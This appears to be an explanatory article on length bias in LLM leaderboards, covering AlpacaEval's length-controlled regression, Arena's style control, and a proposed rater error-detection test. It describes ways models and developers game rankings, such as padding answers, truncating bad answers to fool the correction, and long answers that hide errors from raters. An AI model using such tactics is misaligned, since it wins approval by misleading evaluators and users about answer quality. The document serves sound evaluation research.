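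The researchers would then write three versions of each answer, all with the same claims and error. One version would be short, one would add true but unnecessary sentences, and one would compress the reasoning into fewer, denser lines. They would also write three versions of correct answers, to account for changes in raters' trust, and would keep the tone constant throughout.

Such a test would have to be much larger than the existing ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 50% to 40% in the share of errors raters catch, researchers would need nearly 400 independent judgments of wrong answers for each version. Palod and colleagues had about 100 in each condition, and Friedman and colleagues had an average of 56 at each length.

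## What length-controlled evaluation corrects

In length-controlled evaluation, evaluators compare models as usual, then estimate statistically how much answer length affected the verdicts and remove that effect. This makes it much harder to climb a ranking by padding answers. But the usual correction removes only an average effect, so a model whose long answers hide more errors than most can keep much of the benefit of length.

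### A regression with length set to zero

AlpacaEval compares a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a fixed baseline, GPT-4 Turbo. An AI judge, also based on GPT-4 Turbo, gives the probability that the model's answer is better, and the average of these probabilities is the model's win rate. The judge tends to prefer longer answers. The designers originally did not correct for this because the data they had analysed showed a similar preference in people. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, developers could exploit the judge's preference in ways that probably would not have worked on people.

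Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They fitted this formula to the judge's verdicts:

$$P(\text{model wins}) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi_{m,b}\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big)$$

The first part, $\theta_m - \theta_b$, is the model's general advantage over the baseline. In the second, $\ell_m$ and $\ell_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the difference between them, and $\phi_{m,b}$ is how strongly length sways the judge. The tanh function levels off at 1, so a difference of one standard deviation counts as 0.76 and a difference of two counts as only 0.96. In the last part, which allows for difficulty, $\gamma_x$ describes how hard instruction $x$ is for the baseline, and $\psi_m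 - \psi_b$ adjusts this for the model.

Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of each instruction once, using all the models, and then fit the other terms for each model separately. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the scores of the old ones. To get the length-controlled win rate, they set the length term to zero, recalculate the probability of a win for every instruction and take the average.

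Suppose a model's general advantage is −0.4, its length coefficient is 0.8, and the difficulty term is zero. If its answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, the length term adds 0.61 and the model has a 55% chance of winning. Without the length term, its chance is 40%.

### What happened to padding

To see how easily developers could game the test, Dubois and colleagues asked six models for concise answers and then for answers with as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates of five of these models against GPT-4 Turbo's ordinary answers.

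| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9% | 41.9% | 50.0% | 50.0% | 64.3% | 51.6% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7% | 23.0% | 18.3% | 23.7% | 24.6% | 23.2% |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4% | 21.6% | 15.8% | 30.2% | 23.2% | 33.8% |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2% | 18.2% | 15.7% | 25.3% | 24.4% | 30.3% |
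| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4% | 15.8% | 9.2% | 19.3% | 12.8% | 22.0% |

GPT-4 Turbo could beat its ordinary answers 64% of the time just by writing more, but the correction reduced this to 52%. The improvement is less clear for some other models. The gap between verbose and concise answers shrank only from 13.8 to 12.2 points for the June 2023 version of GPT-4, and it grew slightly for GPT-3.5. Dubois and colleagues measure the spread in win rates relative to the average, which the correction raised for these models. By that measure, the spread fell from 25% to 10% overall. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, since a thorough answer can include useful information that a concise one leaves out.

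Models with short answers gained the most on the leaderboard when length was controlled for. The June 2023 GPT-4, whose answers were a little over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places. A version of Mistral trained with DPO, whose answers were 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places.

The correction also creates a new way to cheat. A developer could cut a model's bad answers to a few characters and leave its good ones alone. Because the very short answers would nearly always lose, the regression would attribute their losses to length and predict a high win rate for answers of normal length. When Dubois and colleagues did this to GPT-4's answers, the raw win rate was 3.7% and the corrected one was 25.9%. They reduced the corrected figure to 12.2% by penalising large values of $\phi_{m,b}$, which makes the regression attribute losses to the model before attributing them to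 length. A simpler correction, which averages separate win rates for longer and shorter answers, was far easier to cheat this way.

Controlling for length also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, which is based on human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between the two rose from 0.94 to 0.98, although the increase was not quite significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.07).

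However, the Arena ranking still included people's preference for longer answers. Removing the effect of length from GPT-4's verdicts made them more like those of people who were also influenced by length. This is probably because GPT-4 overvalued length more than people did, as Zhang and colleagues found. Closer agreement with voters doesn't show that the corrected ranking penalises errors that voters miss. Dubois and colleagues warn that Arena's voters may focus on surface features instead of qualities such as factual accuracy. AI judges can also miss what matters, since *Style Outweighs Substance* found that their preferences did not correlate with more concrete measures of alignment.

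### Style control in the Arena rankings

LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) applied a similar regression to the human votes themselves. LMSYS, the group behind Chatbot Arena, already calculated each model's score with the Bradley-Terry formula, using one strength, $\beta$, per model. Style control adds four features of the answers:

$$P(\text{A wins}) = \sigma\big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \gamma_1 z_1 + \gamma_2 z_2 + \gamma_3 z_3 + \gamma_4 z_4\big)$$

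The features, $z_1$ to $z_4$, compare the two answers' token counts and their numbers of lists, headers and bold elements. For each feature, LMSYS divides the difference between the two counts by their sum, then normalises the result. A 20-token difference therefore counts for much more between answers of 20 and 40 tokens than between answers of 500 and 520. Each $\gamma$ is the same for every model, unlike AlpacaEval's length coefficient.

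| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Length matters far more than formatting in this regression. If one unit is one standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit advantage in length raises a model's chance of beating an equally strong model from 50% to about 56%, while the same advantage in lists raises it to less than 51%. Without length in the regression, the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large, so much of the apparent appeal of lists seems to come from the length of the answers that contain them.

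With all four features controlled, several models moved a long way:

| Model | Overall rank | Rank on hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o-latest | 1 to 1 | 1 to 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 to 4 | 2 to 1 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 to 6 | 4 to 3 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 to 10 | 14 to 7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 to 11 | 4 to 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 to 18 | 5 to 13 |

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, later experimented with controlling for more features. *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, by Chen, Chiang and colleagues, added emoji counts and the answer's tone, as classified by a language model. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time. Arena reports that when it controlled for style and tone, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell in the ranking, while Claude 3.7 rose. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that it had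 customised this version of Maverick to optimise for human preference.

The text ranking still used style control by default in October 2026, according to LLM Reference's tracking page, *Chatbot Arena*. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records that the search ranking returned to the plain Bradley-Terry formula by default in August 2025, because style had different effects there and Arena wanted to study them. In May 2026, Arena used the same kind of regression to correct for two other biases, towards the answer on the left and towards models from the same organisation as earlier turns in the conversation. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) describes style control for a rival ranking.

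### If the answers were equally long

Both methods estimate the verdict the same judges would give if the two answers were equally long. They base the estimate on how verdicts varied with length in actual comparisons, without shortening the answers or asking the judges to reread them.

One objection to adjusting for length is that longer answers can contain more useful content. If a driver asks which documents she needs to register a car, an answer that lists all five will be longer than one that lists only three, and the adjustment will take away some of the credit it deserves for being more complete. LMSYS acknowledges this problem and gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which can make an answer both longer and better. Dubois and colleagues say their method assumes that people want to compare the models at equal length.

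Evaluators can show both results. Arena, for example, publishes its text, vision, search and document rankings with and without style control, so a reader who values fuller answers can use the rankings without it.

Length control applies the same adjustment to every model, so it removes only the average effect of length on scores. If length typically gains a long answer five points, and one model's extra material gains it nine, the adjustment removes five. The other four stay in the model's score because it used the space better than other models that write as much.

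Hu and colleagues, who separate the information in an answer from its other merits, control for length without the regression. Their test, AdapAlpaca, compares each answer with a reference answer from the same length range, so a long answer has to beat another long answer. DPO also improved the TÜLU 2 models' results on this test, but by less than on ordinary AlpacaEval. Length therefore seems to explain some of the improvement on AlpacaEval, but not all of it.

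Matching also avoids a weakness in AlpacaEval's regression. If a model's answers were always longer than the baseline's by about the same amount, the length term would hardly vary, so the regression could not separate the effect of length from the model's general strength. The penalty on $\phi_{m,b}$ would then leave most of the length effect in the model's score. But two matched answers of 600 words may still both be hard to check, and a judge may choose the one whose mistake is harder to find.

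If length control removes only the average gain from length, a model keeps any gain above that average, whether it comes from useful content or from hiding errors.

### A less accurate model that stays ahead

Suppose raters approve every right answer and every wrong answer whose error they miss. Model A writes short answers and is right 70% of the time, and raters catch 80% of its errors. Model B writes long answers and is right only 60% of the time, but raters catch just 30% of its errors. Their approval rates are

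$$\text{A: } 0.70 + 0.30 \times 0.20 = 76\%, \qquad \text{B: } 0.60 + 0.40 \times 0.70 = 88\%$$

If the pooled length adjustment is five points, B drops to 83% and still leads A by seven.

The adjustment could be this small even if length helps B a great deal. If raters would catch 80% of B's errors in shorter answers, B gains $0.40 \times (0.80 - 0.30)$, or 20 points, from its length. Suppose only a quarter of the long-winded models in the ranking are like B, and length makes no difference to approval of the rest. The average gain is five points, so an adjustment that removes the average leaves B with the other 15.

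A larger deduction would not solve the problem because it would also penalize Model C. Model C writes long answers too, but it is right 80% of the time, and raters catch 80% of its errors regardless of answer length.

| Model | Answers | Right | Errors caught | Wrong and approved | Approved | After a 5-point deduction | After a 20-point deduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Short | 70% | 80% | 6% | 76% | 76% | 76% |
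| B | Long | 60% | 30% | 28% | 88% | 83% | 68% |
| C | Long | 80% | 80% | 4% | 84% | 79% | 64% |

Deducting the full 20 points would correctly put B below A, which is more accurate, but it would also put C, the most accurate model, last. B and C both write long answers, so they lose the same amount, and no such deduction can put C ahead of B. Real rankings adjust the odds of winning a comparison instead of subtracting points from an approval rate, but the same problem arises.

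AlpacaEval might do better, since it fits a separate length coefficient for each model. If B's longest answers won more often than its shorter ones, the correction could lower B's score more than C's. But the coefficient would be the same if those answers won because they were more complete. The regression uses only the verdicts and the lengths, which don't show whether an answer was right.

The estimated effect of length can be zero even when raters miss more errors in long answers, as in the earlier example where raters also disliked reading them. A length adjustment would then change nothing.

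Neither method corrects for density when answers are the same length. Suppose one 200-token answer spells out four steps and another of the same length covers ten. The length difference is zero, so the length adjustment is also zero, whatever the coefficient. A developer who optimised for length-controlled scores might cut words but keep all the claims, leaving readers with more to check per line.

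Evaluators could add density to the regression, as Arena did with emojis and tone. They could then estimate how much voters like or dislike dense answers on average, but not how many errors voters miss because of the density.

### Counting the errors that raters miss

To measure how often raters miss errors, evaluators need answers whose correctness they already know. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji gave deliberately flawed answers to crowd workers, experts and AI judges. Answers with factual errors got better ratings than answers that were too short or ungrammatical. The raters may have missed the factual errors, or noticed them and minded them less, so an evaluation should also ask raters directly whether each answer is right.

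Tracking what users do after reading an answer would not be enough, because a user who overlooks an error has no reason to retry or complain. Arena has ranked AI agents partly by signals such as retries and expressions of disapproval since June 2026. An index it launched in October 2026 measures failures more directly, including false attribution and deceptive completion, but the detection rate also depends on which failures the user noticed.

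An evaluation based on detection could work like this:

1. Evaluators collect a model's answers to questions with known solutions, and experts confirm which answers are right.
2. They copy each right answer and plant one error in the copy, at a randomly chosen step, and carry its consequences through to the conclusion.
3. They write a short and a long version of both, keeping the claims and the error the same, and randomly choose which version each rater sees.
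4. Raters judge a mixture of right and wrong answers under their usual time limit and pay. No rater sees the same question twice.
5. The evaluators report the share of right answers that raters accept and the share of wrong answers that they catch, separately for each length.

Because each wrong answer starts as a right answer to the same question, differences in question difficulty can't explain why raters reject one and accept the other. Randomising the length separates its effect from those of the model's other habits. The figures for right answers show how much of any change is just greater trust. Adding a third, denser version would also test the effect of density.

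Training a model on ratings may select for unusually convincing errors, and planted errors have not gone through that selection. Raters could therefore catch most of the planted errors while missing most of the model's own. Evaluators should also include the model's natural errors, at both lengths, and report them separately.

In the example, this evaluation would replace B's 88% approval rate with its accuracy, which is 60%, and the share of its errors that raters catch, which is 30%. If raters caught 80% of the errors when the answers were shorter, the length was making errors harder to catch. If they still caught only about 30%, there would be another cause, perhaps a confident tone or false facts that sound plausible. Model C would not lose credit for its length, because raters catch its errors equally well in both versions.

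About 400 independent judgments of wrong answers would estimate a detection rate to within roughly five percentage points. Testing two lengths, with as many right answers as wrong ones, would take 1,600 judgments per model. That number is not unusual for a public ranking. The preview version of Grok-3 has 9,871 votes in a copy of the 2025 Arena ranking on Hugging Face. Finding suitable answers is harder. Arena's visitors ask their own questions, which rarely come with an answer key, so evaluators would need a separate set of questions with known answers and would have to keep it out of the models' training data.

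Researchers can measure a model's accuracy with an answer key alone. They use raters to learn how many errors people would approve on questions that have no key. Those questions are probably harder to check, so the share of errors raters catch on questions with known answers likely overestimates the share they would catch on questions without them.
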